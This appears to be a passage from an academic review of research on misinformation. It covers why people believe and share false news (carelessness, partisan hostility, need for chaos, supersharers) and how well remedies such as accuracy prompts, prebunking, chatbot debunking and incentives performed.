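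Far-fetched headlines also make carelessness look more important, because readers can tell they are false if they stop to think. Fact-checkers may be particularly likely to investigate outrageous stories. If so, experiments that take their false headlines from fact-checking websites test reflection on the kind of headline where it helps most.

The choice of headlines could also affect comparisons between the parties. In Pennycook and Rand's first study, Clinton supporters had better discernment than Trump supporters, and the gap was widest for pro-Democratic headlines. In the second study, which used a partly different set of headlines, Trump supporters did slightly better on pro-Republican ones. However, political slant cannot explain the whole difference, because Clinton supporters also did better on the non-political headlines in the first study. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the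 two parties' supporters encounter different information in everyday life, and cite evidence that Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites.

### Judging headlines in an artificial setting

In almost all of the 31 experiments, half of the headlines were false. Real news contains far fewer falsehoods, so wrongly rejecting true headlines can matter more than believing false ones. Suppose that someone judges 70 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones to be true. If 5 of every 100 headlines she sees are false, she will reject 28 or 29 true ones and believe one or two false ones. She would probably be less suspicious outside the experiment, so she would reject fewer true headlines and believe more of the false ones. The average threshold for judging a headline true in an experiment is therefore a poor measure of how gullible people are in daily life.

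Experiments also ask people directly whether each headline is accurate. Pennycook and Rand accept that this may make participants more analytical and objective than usual, a possibility that Kahan suggested to them. People scrolling through social media may be looking for entertainment or news of their friends, and nobody asks them to judge anything. Carelessness could therefore be much more common there than the experiments indicate, and so could partisan bias, if thinking about accuracy temporarily makes loyalty less important.

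Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that the answers in most of these tests have no consequences, and call for more research on what people do after seeing false information. A parent who calls a vaccine rumour true in an online survey might check it carefully before deciding whether to vaccinate her child.

Sultan and colleagues found that discernment was 0.60 higher among participants from Mechanical Turk than among those from Lucid, another recruitment service, and that showing a headline's source raised discernment by 0.44. These differences are about as large as the estimates for analytic thinking and party, so small features of the setting can matter as much as the traits that researchers want to study. Participants from one service may pay more attention, and a reader who recognises a newspaper's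 name may not need to think much about the headline.

Most of this evidence also comes from the United States, where researchers can sort nearly every political headline into one of two camps. In countries with many parties, a headline may suit several of them, which makes partisan bias harder to define and measure. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026) uses the same distinction between discernment and threshold to study how people judge claims about Russia's war against Ukraine.

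## Who shares false news, and with what motive

Headline experiments record which stories people say they believe, but a story spreads only if people pass it on. To find out who shares false news, Osmundsen and colleagues linked the survey answers of 2,337 American Twitter users to 2.7 million tweets. The polling company YouGov ran the survey in the winter of 2018–19 and asked respondents for their Twitter usernames. The researchers searched the tweets for links to websites that journalists and scholars had listed as publishers of fake news.

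They used the data to compare three theories. If people share fake news out of ignorance, sharers should do badly on tests of reflection and political knowledge. If they want to disrupt a political system they despise, cynicism about politics should predict sharing. And if they want to attack the opposing party, the people who most dislike that party should share the most and pick stories that damage it.

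### Dislike of the other party

Only about 4 per cent of the users' links to news went to fake-news sites. One per cent of the users, about 23 people, shared roughly 75 per cent of those links, and all of them came from 11 per cent of the users.

Dislike of the opposing party was the best predictor of sharing fake news. People who disliked it most were 21 percentage points more likely to share pro-Republican fake news than people who disliked it least, and 6 points more likely to share pro-Democratic fake news. Political cynicism added 6 to 10 points, which gives the disruption theory some support. Cognitive reflection made no significant difference.

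The result for reflection does not necessarily contradict the headline experiments, in which reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Someone who can spot a false headline when a researcher asks may not bother to do so on Twitter. The experiments also found only a weak link between reflection and discernment. Osmundsen and colleagues could easily have missed an equally weak link with sharing, because only about 250 people in their sample shared any fake news.

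Osmundsen and colleagues found that the same hostility predicted the sharing of partisan news from credible outlets. Hostility therefore explains why people share stories that damage their opponents, but not why some of them choose false stories.

### Why people shared more pro-Republican fake news

Osmundsen and colleagues think supporters of both parties have the same motive, to attack the other side, and that Republicans share more fake news because established newspapers publish fewer stories they can use against Democrats. They used software to rate how positive or negative the wording was in more than 500,000 news headlines. Democrats who wanted to attack Republicans could find plenty of negative headlines in mainstream news. Republicans who wanted equally damaging stories about Democrats had to look beyond it, and some of what they found came from fake-news sites.

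The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test with these data. A Republican was president when people posted most of these tweets, and journalists usually criticise whoever is in power. If supply is the cause, the gap should narrow when a Democrat is president and mainstream headlines become more critical of Democrats. Other explanations would predict a more lasting gap. One is that Republicans are somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones, as they were in the 31 experiments that Sultan and colleagues combined.

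The figures of 21 and 6 points also exaggerate the difference in how the two sides respond to hostility. In an invented example, hostility raises the chance of sharing pro-Republican fake news from 7 to 28 per cent, and pro-Democratic fake news from 2 to 8 per cent. These increases match the published figures, yet the chance quadruples in both cases. The increase in percentage points is smaller for pro-Democratic stories because fewer people share them to begin with.

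### Who was in the study, and what counted as fake news

According to Marie and Petersen, who later reanalysed the data, YouGov had invited 27,000 Twitter users. Fewer than one in ten ended up in the sample. A separate review found that respondents who gave researchers access to their tweets resembled the other respondents who supplied a valid account name. This is reassuring about the last step of recruitment, but it provides little evidence about the people who ignored the invitation. People who knowingly spread falsehoods have a good reason to withhold their account names from researchers, so the study may understate the importance of disruption.

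The researchers also judged websites instead of individual stories, so they counted true reports from listed sites as fake news and did not count falsehoods that users typed themselves. This method would have missed most sharing of the Springfield rumour, because it spread through a screenshot, a politician's posts and memes.

Results can depend on which list of fake-news sites researchers use. In their reanalysis, Marie and Petersen tested whether people shared more news that suited their politics when they thought their followers agreed with them. For fake news, the answer differed between two published lists. In one pair of models, which left out the heaviest 1 per cent of sharers, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived agreement among followers was associated with 46 per cent fewer fake-news links on the first list and 84 per cent more on the second, both statistically significant.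 These results concern followers' agreement rather than hostility, but they show how fragile findings about such rare behaviour can be.

Correlations also cannot establish that hostility causes sharing, because reading and posting attacks on the other party might make people hate it more. In *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization*, Calianos, Byles and colleagues (2021) tested whether hostility affects sharing by changing people's hostility in an experiment. This had no measurable effect on whether they intended to share true or false news. Reminding people about accuracy did make them more discerning about what they shared, at least among those who said they shared political content. A short experiment can only slightly change a dislike that has grown over years, so hostility may still matter in the long run. But the experiment does not support the claim that polarisation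 is the primary motive for sharing fake news.

The conclusion covers only political news on one platform. A study of political stories is more likely to find political motives for sharing, while the survey about houseflies and pepper was less likely to find them.

### Indifference to the truth of what one shares

Osmundsen and colleagues tested whether people who share false news are ignorant or unreflective, but other vices might also lead someone to share a falsehood. Imagine a man who is good at puzzles, knows a lot about politics and would see through most fake stories if he thought about them. When a story embarrasses the other party, he posts it without asking whether it is true. He would do well on every test of ignorance in the study, and the researchers would attribute his behaviour to polarisation.

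His indifference to whether a story is true still looks like an epistemic vice. Cassam's definition in *Vices of the Mind* covers traits and attitudes that obstruct acquiring or sharing knowledge, and this man regularly misleads his followers. He could also fairly be criticised for it. If many sharers are like him, they choose stories out of hostility and post even false ones because they don't care whether they are true.

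The Epistemic Vice Scale would probably miss him too, because he may love learning and not care about accuracy only when attacking his opponents. He is hard to classify, since an attitude that appears only in party conflict could be his own vice or an effect of the conflict.

The Twitter data cannot show how common such people are, because nobody asked the users whether they believed the stories they shared. Perach and colleagues (2023), in *Why do people share political information and misinformation online*, point out that people often believe the false information they pass on. A hostile partisan may share a false story that an opponent is corrupt because her hostility has convinced her that it is true. In the formula for sharing, her hostility would then raise the chance that she believes the story, whereas the indifferent man's hostility raises the chance that he shares it whether or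 not he believes it.

### The few people who share most

Only 23 of the 2,337 people in Osmundsen's sample shared most of the fake news, which is too few to learn much about them. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed a larger sample of 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3 per cent, accounted for 80 per cent of the tweets that linked to fake-news sites. At that rate, a sample the size of Osmundsen's would contain about seven such people.

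These "supersharers" were mostly sharing other political news:

| Average per day | Links to political news | Links to fake-news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Supersharers | 15.9 | 2.8 |
| Heaviest sharers of other political news | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| All voters in the panel | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Roughly one in six of a supersharer's political links went to a fake-news site. Supersharers posted about 50 times as many political links as the average voter, so they would have shared about 50 times as much fake news even if it had made up the same proportion of their political links as of the average voter's. Much of the concentration therefore comes from how active they are. Activity is only part of the explanation, however, because supersharers shared about three times as many political links as other very active users but nearly 30 times as many links to fake-news sites.

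About 5 per cent of the voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for signs of automation and estimated that at most 7 per cent of the supersharers' accounts were bots. Three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, and the simplest explanation is that these people retweeted manually.

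The average supersharer was 58, 17 years older than the average voter in the panel. Women made up 59 per cent of the group and Republicans 64 per cent, and women were overrepresented only among the Republicans. Supersharers lived in areas where people had on average 0.3 fewer years of education, a difference too small to explain much. Their age is also evidence against explaining their behaviour simply as poor judgement, since older people did better than younger ones in the combined headline experiments. However, online studies may attract untypical older people.

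Baribi-Bartov and colleagues say they do not know whether supersharers act as political activists, share falsehoods unintentionally or mean to mislead people. Their data contain no measure of hostility, reflection or vice, so every theory of motive has a large gap in its evidence. Osmundsen and colleagues mainly show how people who are likely to share fake news differ from those who are not, but the amount in circulation depends on why a few thousand people share it every day.

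A list of supersharers would also leave out some of the most influential accounts. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna et al., 2024) includes politicians and influencers such as Donald Trump Jr. among the leading spreaders. Such people may post for professional reasons, which a theory about ordinary voters will not cover.

In *Tu crois que c'est vrai*, the sociologist Manon Berriche (2024) found a similar concentration in France. Berriche identified the French Twitter users who had shared at least one item that fact-checkers had rated as fake news. Using ratings of individual items avoided counting every story on a suspect website as false. The study combined an analysis of these users' activity with online observation and interviews. The sharers were a small, highly active group near the extremes of the political spectrum. They were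 no less educated or cognitively able than other users, but they were more politicised and more critical of institutions.

Berriche's results agree with those of Osmundsen and colleagues about ignorance. They fit an explanation based on polarisation between two parties less well, because criticism of institutions is closer to the cynicism that came second in the American study. French voters on the far left and the far right may both distrust the government, the courts and the press, and share false stories about them.

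### The need for chaos

In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define the need for chaos as a wish to start again by destroying existing structures. They measure it with statements such as one about political institutions that ends "just let them all burn". They expect it in people who want to dominate others but feel they have lost status. Most respondents scored low, and the average was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

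We would expect partisans to share rumours that hurt the other party, and chaos-seekers to share rumours about anyone in power. In five surveys, Petersen and colleagues asked Americans whether they believed, and might share, rumours about both parties that had circulated online. One alleged that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government" against Trump, and another that a Republican tax bill would stop Medicare from covering cancer treatment.

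People with a greater need for chaos were more willing to share both kinds of rumour, including those about their own party. An increase of one standard deviation in this need raised willingness to share by about 10 points on a 100-point scale (4 to 19 points, depending on the survey) and belief by about 7 points. Party affected which rumours people endorsed, as expected, but it mattered more for belief than for sharing.

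Petersen and colleagues suggest that partisanship and the need for chaos may be equally strong motives, but their comparison doesn't quite show this. They recorded which party people belonged to but not how much they hated the other one, which was the best predictor in the Twitter study. They also compared a one-standard-deviation change in the need for chaos with a complete switch from Republican to Democrat, and there is no natural way to say whether those changes are equally large.

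Acquiescence is another concern, as it was for the Epistemic Vice Scale. Someone who agrees with every statement will seem to want chaos and to believe and share every rumour about both parties, which is the pattern the theory predicts. Petersen and colleagues took more precautions against this than Meyer and colleagues. One survey used a version of the scale with two reversed statements, and another reversed the questions about the rumours, so that agreement meant disbelief or refusal to share. The relationship between wanting chaos and believing or sharing rumours was still significant in both. Inattentive respondents may have inflated it in the other surveys, but they are unlikely to have created it.

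In one of the five surveys, people also chose the rumours they were most motivated to share and rated four possible reasons. Those with a greater need for chaos were slightly more likely to say that the rumour would help mobilise people against groups they disliked or would amuse their friends, and slightly less likely to say that it came closest to the truth. Each difference was only 3 or 4 points out of 100. People with a greater need for chaos also believed more rumours, so many of them may think a rumour is true but share it for other reasons.

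The need for chaos therefore resembles the indifference of the man with the puzzles, except that he wants to hurt one party and chaos-seekers want to hurt both. Petersen and colleagues think this need develops when a certain kind of person feels pushed aside, so both character and circumstances contribute.

Two other studies had similar findings. Dolan (2023), in *The “need for chaos” is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories*, describes survey research that found the need for chaos mattered more than partisanship or ideology in whether people shared such theories online. Dolan (2021), in *Study finds conservatives with a need for chaos…*, reports on experiments in which a lack of conscientiousness also played a part. Psychologists use "conscientiousness" to mean being careful and dependable, so a lack of it is fairly close to carelessness. If both traits matter mainly among conservatives,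 a small and untypical group of them could produce much of the difference between the parties.

All of this evidence comes from what people say they would share. Marie and Petersen cite research that found a correlation of 0.44 between people's stated willingness to share political headlines and how much those headlines were actually shared on social media. Stated intentions therefore help predict real sharing, but they leave most of its variation unexplained.

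### Sharing for an audience

People may also post a story because of who will see it. Marie and Petersen used data from Osmundsen's study in which 1,308 users answered questions about their followers' politics. By their model's estimates, users who thought their followers strongly disagreed with them shared about 8 real news stories from outlets that suited their own politics and 11 from outlets that did not. For users who thought their followers strongly agreed with them, the estimates were about 48 and 1.

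This could mean that people adapt to their followers, or that they attract followers by what they post. To separate the two, Marie and Petersen ran an experiment with 1,735 Democrats and Republicans. Participants imagined belonging to a hobby group on Facebook whose members were either strong Democrats or strong Republicans, and said whether they would share each of 26 news stories there. They were more willing to share stories that suited their politics when the group was on their side. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations for false stories that attacked opponents, 0.25 for other false stories, and slightly more for true ones. The group's politics had almost no effect on their willingness to share stories that suited the other side.

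These results suggest that approval matters, but not that it matters more for hostile stories. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect, because they described an audience more predictable than real ones usually are. Participants read that the group's members were mean to people who disagreed with them, praised those who agreed, and would certainly like anyone who posted what they wanted to hear. In another experiment, with 1,637 people, Marie and Petersen found that people also shared news because they thought it was accurate or because it fitted their moral convictions, so the wish to please others is one reason among several.

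Many likes may not have the same effect as approval from one's own side. Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Political Predispositions not Popularity*, used a survey experiment in Denmark to study why people like, comment on and share political posts on Facebook. People's existing feelings about the parties predicted engagement, but a post's popularity did not.

People who do not share what their friends share may also lose contact with them. Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*, tracked 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Users who did not join the rest of their group in sharing fake news had less contact with its members afterwards. There could be other reasons for this. Someone losing interest in politics, for example, might both post less and talk less to political friends. But if people do pull away from friends who don't share, someone with no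 strong feelings about the other party could share a false story to keep her friends.

According to PsyPost's *People share fake news because they don't want to be ostracized from their social circles*, Lawson and colleagues leave open whether social pressure leads people to share stories they know are false or gradually convinces them that the stories are true. In the first case, the pressure would affect only sharing, so a survey of beliefs would not detect it.

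Concern for reputation can also discourage people from sharing false news. Marie and Petersen cite evidence that people avoid posting it partly because they fear losing credibility. Whether an audience encourages or discourages falsehood probably depends on whether its members would notice it and mind.

### Inattention and sharing without belief

People sometimes share a story that they would call false if asked. They may do so out of carelessness, without considering whether it is true, in which case they would not share it if they stopped to think. Or they may know or suspect that it is false and share it anyway, to hurt someone, please their friends or get a laugh.

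In *The psychology of fake news*, Pennycook and Rand attribute most of the gap between what people believe and what they share to inattention. In one experiment, participants who had to rate each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it shared 51 per cent fewer false headlines than participants who gave no ratings, which suggests that inattention caused about half of the sharing of false headlines. Another 33 per cent of that sharing was due to mistakes rather than inattention, since participants had rated the false headlines accurate. They shared the remaining 16 per cent after rating the headlines inaccurate.

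The figure of 51 per cent may be too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false might be embarrassed to say that she would share it, which she would not have to admit on Twitter. In *Who knowingly shares false political information online*, Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues (2023) found that 14 per cent of respondents in a US survey said they had knowingly shared false political information. These respondents had a greater need for chaos than the others. As with the reports of drinking bleach, some of them may have clicked "yes" without reading.

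Inattention is also not always a vice. A careful person may thoughtlessly forward a headline while waiting for a bus, on an app that prompts her only to say whether she likes it. Calling her careless by disposition would require evidence that she does this regularly and in other settings too.

The experiment measured sharing by ordinary participants, who share little of the fake news on Twitter. If everyone except the supersharers accounts for 20 per cent of the links to fake-news sites, and half of their sharing is due to inattention, then their inattention explains only a tenth of the total. Explaining the rest depends largely on the supersharers' motives. Someone who has posted nearly three such links a day for months might habitually not check them, might believe the stories, or might not care whether they are true. Nobody has yet asked enough supersharers to find out.

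## What each explanation predicts about remedies, and how the remedies performed

If a remedy removes the cause of a problem, the problem should shrink. Each explanation of misinformation therefore implies that some remedies will work better than others.

| If misinformation spreads mainly because of | This should help | This should disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Reminding people to consider accuracy | Teaching skills that people have but do not use |
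| Gullibility | Teaching people to spot manipulation, so that they doubt false news but not true news | Reminding people to think, if they trust the source anyway |
| Dogmatism | Changing people's character over years | Presenting evidence |
| Party loyalty and hostility | Corrections from co-partisans, or less hostility between parties | Lessons that leave loyalties alone |
| A large supply of false claims | Changing sources and platforms | Training readers while the supply grows |

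Trials test these predictions only indirectly, because a remedy that works through a cause has an effect that is the product of two quantities:

effect of the remedy = change in the cause × effect of the cause on misinformation

Suppose a short video reduces hostility between parties by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of hostility raises sharing by 0.3 standard deviations. The video would then reduce sharing by only 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that. A smaller trial would probably miss the effect, even though hostility increases sharing in this example.

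A remedy's success can also mislead us about the cause of a problem, because a remedy can work without addressing that cause. For example, seat belts save lives in drunk-driving crashes, even though a lack of seat belts doesn't cause those crashes.

### Reminders about accuracy

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether news is true without telling them which stories are false. In the most common version, participants judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they say which other headlines they would share.

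One research group ran 20 such experiments with 26,863 participants between 2017 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts reduced average willingness to share false headlines from 0.34 to 0.31, about 10 per cent, and left willingness to share true ones at about 0.40. The gap between true and false headlines grew by about 70 per cent, but that percentage is large only because the gap was so small to begin with. The prompts had the most effect on headlines that other people had rated implausible. The carelessness explanation predicts this, because a reminder can only stop people from sharing stories they would doubt if they thought about them.

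The result also holds outside the United States. In *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about Covid-19, and a prompt reduced the sharing of false ones by 9.4 per cent. However, an independent replication, *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, reports no effect among the first 701 participants. After the researchers recruited 882 more, they found a small improvement, with a p-value of 0.017 before any statistical correction.

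Researchers who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans analysed 21 experiments together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports that in all 70 versions of their analysis, the prompts made Republicans more discerning about what they shared. In half of the versions, the effect differed significantly by party. So some Republicans share false stories for reasons that a reminder can overcome, but party loyalty may make reminders less effective.

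These experiments asked people what they would share, whereas Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report what happened on real platforms. A team at Meta replaced about three ordinary adverts with accuracy messages over three weeks, in an experiment covering 33 million American Facebook users. In the hour after the first message, people who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6 per cent less likely to share any. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no difference.

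An academic team sent about three adverts about accuracy a day, for at least eight days, to active Twitter users who had recently shared unreliable content. These users shared 3.7 per cent less of it than a control group. Only about 60 per cent of them saw an advert, and Lin and Pennycook estimate a 6.3 per cent reduction among those who did. The effect did not fade during the campaign or differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

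Even a small effect can add up as a rumour passes from person to person. In the earlier example, each share of a rumour produced 1.12 new shares. A 6.3 per cent reduction lowers this to 1.05, so a hundred shares would grow to about 162 in the tenth round instead of 311. The rumour would still spread, and the calculation assumes that everyone keeps seeing reminders.

The field experiments are good evidence that some people share misinformation through inattention, because the users in them were not trying to please a researcher. The experiments are a poor guide to how many people do this, because many users scroll past adverts and a stronger reminder might reduce sharing further. But no reminder will stop people who believe the story or don't care whether it is true.

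### Teaching people to spot manipulation

Inoculation, or prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explains how the technique works. One video illustrates fearmongering with an invented headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". In the online game *Bad News*, players learn such techniques by producing misinformation themselves.

If gullibility is the problem, such training should make people better at telling reliable from unreliable news. But it could instead make them more suspicious of all news. The table uses the earlier example of a reader who believes 70 per cent of true headlines and 30 per cent of false ones. Training either raises her threshold for believing a headline by 0.3 or improves her discernment by 0.3, in the units of signal detection theory.

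| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes | True headlines she rejects, out of 95 | False headlines she believes, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Higher threshold only | 59% | 21% | 39 | 1 |
| Better discernment only | 75% | 25% | 24 | 1.25 |

A researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would prefer the training that raised a reader's threshold for believing headlines. But in a feed where 5 per cent of headlines are false, that training would make the reader reject twenty more true headlines for each additional false one she rejected.

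Some teaching does have this side effect. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. The tips reduced belief in mainstream headlines, but reduced belief in false ones more. The game *Bad News* has a weaker record. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that the game did not improve players' ability to tell true Indian headlines from false ones. A reanalysis of earlier experiments had mostly found that it made players call more headlines false without improving their discernment.

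Two larger analyses reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people generally more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier criticism. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more suspicious in general but did not improve discernment. It also found no significant effect of accuracy prompts.

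The choice of test material may explain some of this disagreement. Many inoculation experiments teach people to recognise a technique, then test them on posts that researchers wrote to contain it. Someone can learn to recognise alarming language without learning to recognise falsehood, since some true stories use such language and many false ones don't.

### How long the training lasts, and whether people use it

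Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people in five experiments, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between inoculated participants and a control group.

| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
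| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

Short videos could also remain effective for a month. People's memory of the lesson predicted how long its effect lasted better than their motivation to resist misinformation did. People therefore seem to lose the benefit because they forget the lesson, so a weak effect after a month does not show that they were too dogmatic or partisan to learn.

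*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a much longer effect on Instagram. Of British users who had watched a 19-second video, 60 per cent correctly identified emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66 and 44 per cent. However, the researchers tested only viewers who had watched at least half the video and did not screen the control group in a similar way, so the viewers may have been more patient people who were better at the task anyway. Only about 1 per cent of users answered. The control group also did worse than chance on a question with two possible answers, which suggests that many people misunderstood the question.

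Recognising manipulation when a researcher asks about it is also easier than noticing it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 3,832 people a simulated feed, interrupted partway through by either an inoculation video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video. When the feed contained real tweets, the inoculation video did not reduce likes or shares of emotional posts. It reduced sharing only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts designed to test emotional manipulation. The effect disappeared when the feed also included artificial posts that used other manipulative techniques.

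These experiments measured reactions to emotional language, not to falsehood, so a participant who shared an accurate but angry tweet may still have learned something. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, did measure links to unreliable websites. They ran adverts on Twitter aimed at 967,640 accounts and found no meaningful effect. In their first study, about 0.47 per cent of the links people posted led to unreliable sites in both the inoculation and control groups.

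But probably only about 7.5 per cent of the targeted users saw an advert. If the video had reduced those people's sharing by 10 per cent, the whole group's sharing would have fallen by less than 1 per cent. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found significant effects in opposite directions depending on how many hours they counted before and after the adverts. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about whether people who watch the video share less misinformation.

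Other studies likewise find clearer effects on what people think than on what they do. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, treated users had almost three times the odds of holding accurate beliefs on the tested topics, but their stated intentions to act did not change significantly. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* tested two versions of a game about vaccines. In the combined results of three studies, one version reduced willingness to share misinformation by 0.13 standard deviations and the other had no significant effect.

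This pattern suggests that lack of skill is not the main problem. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pooled results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. The false items came from fact-checkers, so readers may need more help with plausible stories. Most people can already spot far-fetched ones, but they often fail to use that skill.

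### Nine remedies in the same experiment

Supporters of a remedy have often tested it themselves, as in the 20 experiments on accuracy prompts. Pennycook, who helped develop the prompts, also co-wrote the study in which inoculation failed in a simulated feed. A fairer comparison would test rival remedies on the same people and headlines.

*Combating misinformation* compares nine remedies, including prompts, literacy tips, inoculation and debunking, in a study of 33,233 Americans. Participants saw headlines about health and politics, some of them misleading rather than plainly false. A wide variety of the remedies helped people distinguish true headlines from the others, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share.

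The result is encouraging for policy but doesn't help much in choosing between explanations. If remedies for carelessness and gullibility both work, people may have both faults, or the remedies may have a component in common. A lesson about emotional language also reminds people to think about accuracy, and in an experiment participants can get a hint from it of what the researchers hope to see.

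### Longer courses and intellectual virtues

A one-minute video is very unlikely to cure an epistemic vice. To test the vice explanation with a remedy, researchers would have to run a course in something like curiosity or open-mindedness, check that the trait had changed, and then compare belief in false claims between people who took the course and people who did not.

Millar is pessimistic about such teaching and finds no good evidence that educational programmes improve critical thinking in the long term. He also argues that reflection filters out only claims that conflict with what a person already believes.

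A trial in Bihar, India, gives some reason for optimism. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, worked with the state government to offer media-literacy classes over several months to teenagers in 583 villages. More than 13,500 students took part. Those who attended became better at telling true information from false. The effect was still present four months after the course and extended to political claims, although the lessons had focused on health. The students' parents improved too.

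The course's success counts against the view that nothing can be done for people who reason badly. It does not show that the students became more virtuous, because the course taught knowledge and methods as well as habits. The students were young and had chosen to enrol, whereas the typical American supersharer is 58. Someone who has posted fake news every day for months may be much harder to teach, and is unlikely to sign up.

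### Presenting evidence to believers

If dogmatism sustains false beliefs, evidence against them should make little difference. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined results from 56 samples with 27,996 participants and found that interventions reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. Remedies that checked the facts of a conspiracy theory and addressed a person's specific beliefs could reduce them by more than 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers judged 82 per cent of the studies to be at high risk of bias, and few studies followed people for long.

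A chatbot can address each person's own reasons for a belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. The participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later.

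A one-fifth fall in belief is hard to reconcile with the idea that most believers are dogmatic. Cassam's Oliver would have dismissed the chatbot's arguments as part of the cover-up. Perhaps many believers had never met anyone who knew enough to answer their specific arguments. In later experiments, the same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they stopped the chatbot from using facts and evidence, so patient listening alone did not reduce belief.

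However, most participants still leaned towards believing their theory after the conversation, and the most dogmatic people may avoid such studies. Responding to arguments is also not always a virtue. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued for or against theories that participants were uncertain about. It was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. A gullible person, who believes whatever she heard last, would respond in the same way. These trials are therefore evidence against dogmatism as the usual explanation of conspiracy beliefs, but they do not show that the believers were good reasoners.

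Direct corrections can help people even without a chatbot. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compared warnings given before the misinformation with corrections given after it. Corrections reduced people's reliance on AI-generated misinformation, but warnings alone had no significant effect.

### Remedies for partisanship

Some partisans can judge political news more fairly when they have a reason to. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers paid participants for correctly judging political headlines. The payments reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly because participants became more willing to accept true news that favoured the other party. When researchers instead paid participants to identify headlines their political allies would like, participants judged accuracy less well. *The Impact of Prebunking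 Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also found that payments helped people tell true news from false without making them more inclined to judge news false overall.

Partisan bias in headline experiments is partly a matter of motivation, since it shrinks when researchers pay participants to be accurate. Some of the reduction may only mean that participants give fewer answers to show support for their party, as with payments for correct survey answers. Nobody can pay every social media user to be accurate, but social approval is also an incentive, and at present it often rewards stories that suit the group.

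If selective trust is the problem, corrections should work better when they come from a co-partisan. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) tested corrections of the rumour that Barack Obama's health reforms would set up "death panels". A Republican politician's denial could persuade people to reject the rumour whatever their politics. Since it also persuaded Democrats, trust in one's own party cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone had good reason to believe a Republican who denied the rumour, because he was speaking against his party's interest.

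Appealing to party identity without such a messenger may achieve less. When researchers presented accuracy as a conservative value, participants said they cared more about it but did not judge headlines significantly more accurately. Corrections from ordinary users, who may belong to either party, had small and often insignificant effects on belief in false posts about Covid-19. They worked best in India and Brazil and least well in Britain.

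Osmundsen and his co-authors go further in their article for Brookings. They accept that lessons in spotting fake news can reduce its spread, but think they would not address the main problem. A hostile partisan could learn to share only true stories and still choose the ones that make opponents look worst, giving followers a false picture of the other party. They call for reforms to reverse decades of growing inequality and marginalisation. No short experiment can test that proposal, which also assumes that inequality and marginalisation sustain the hostility.

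Researchers know how to reduce partisan hostility a little. Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tried 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans, and many worked. Introducing people to likeable supporters of the other party was among the most effective. But the treatments that most reduced hostility were not the ones that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, so reducing hostility does not automatically improve other attitudes.

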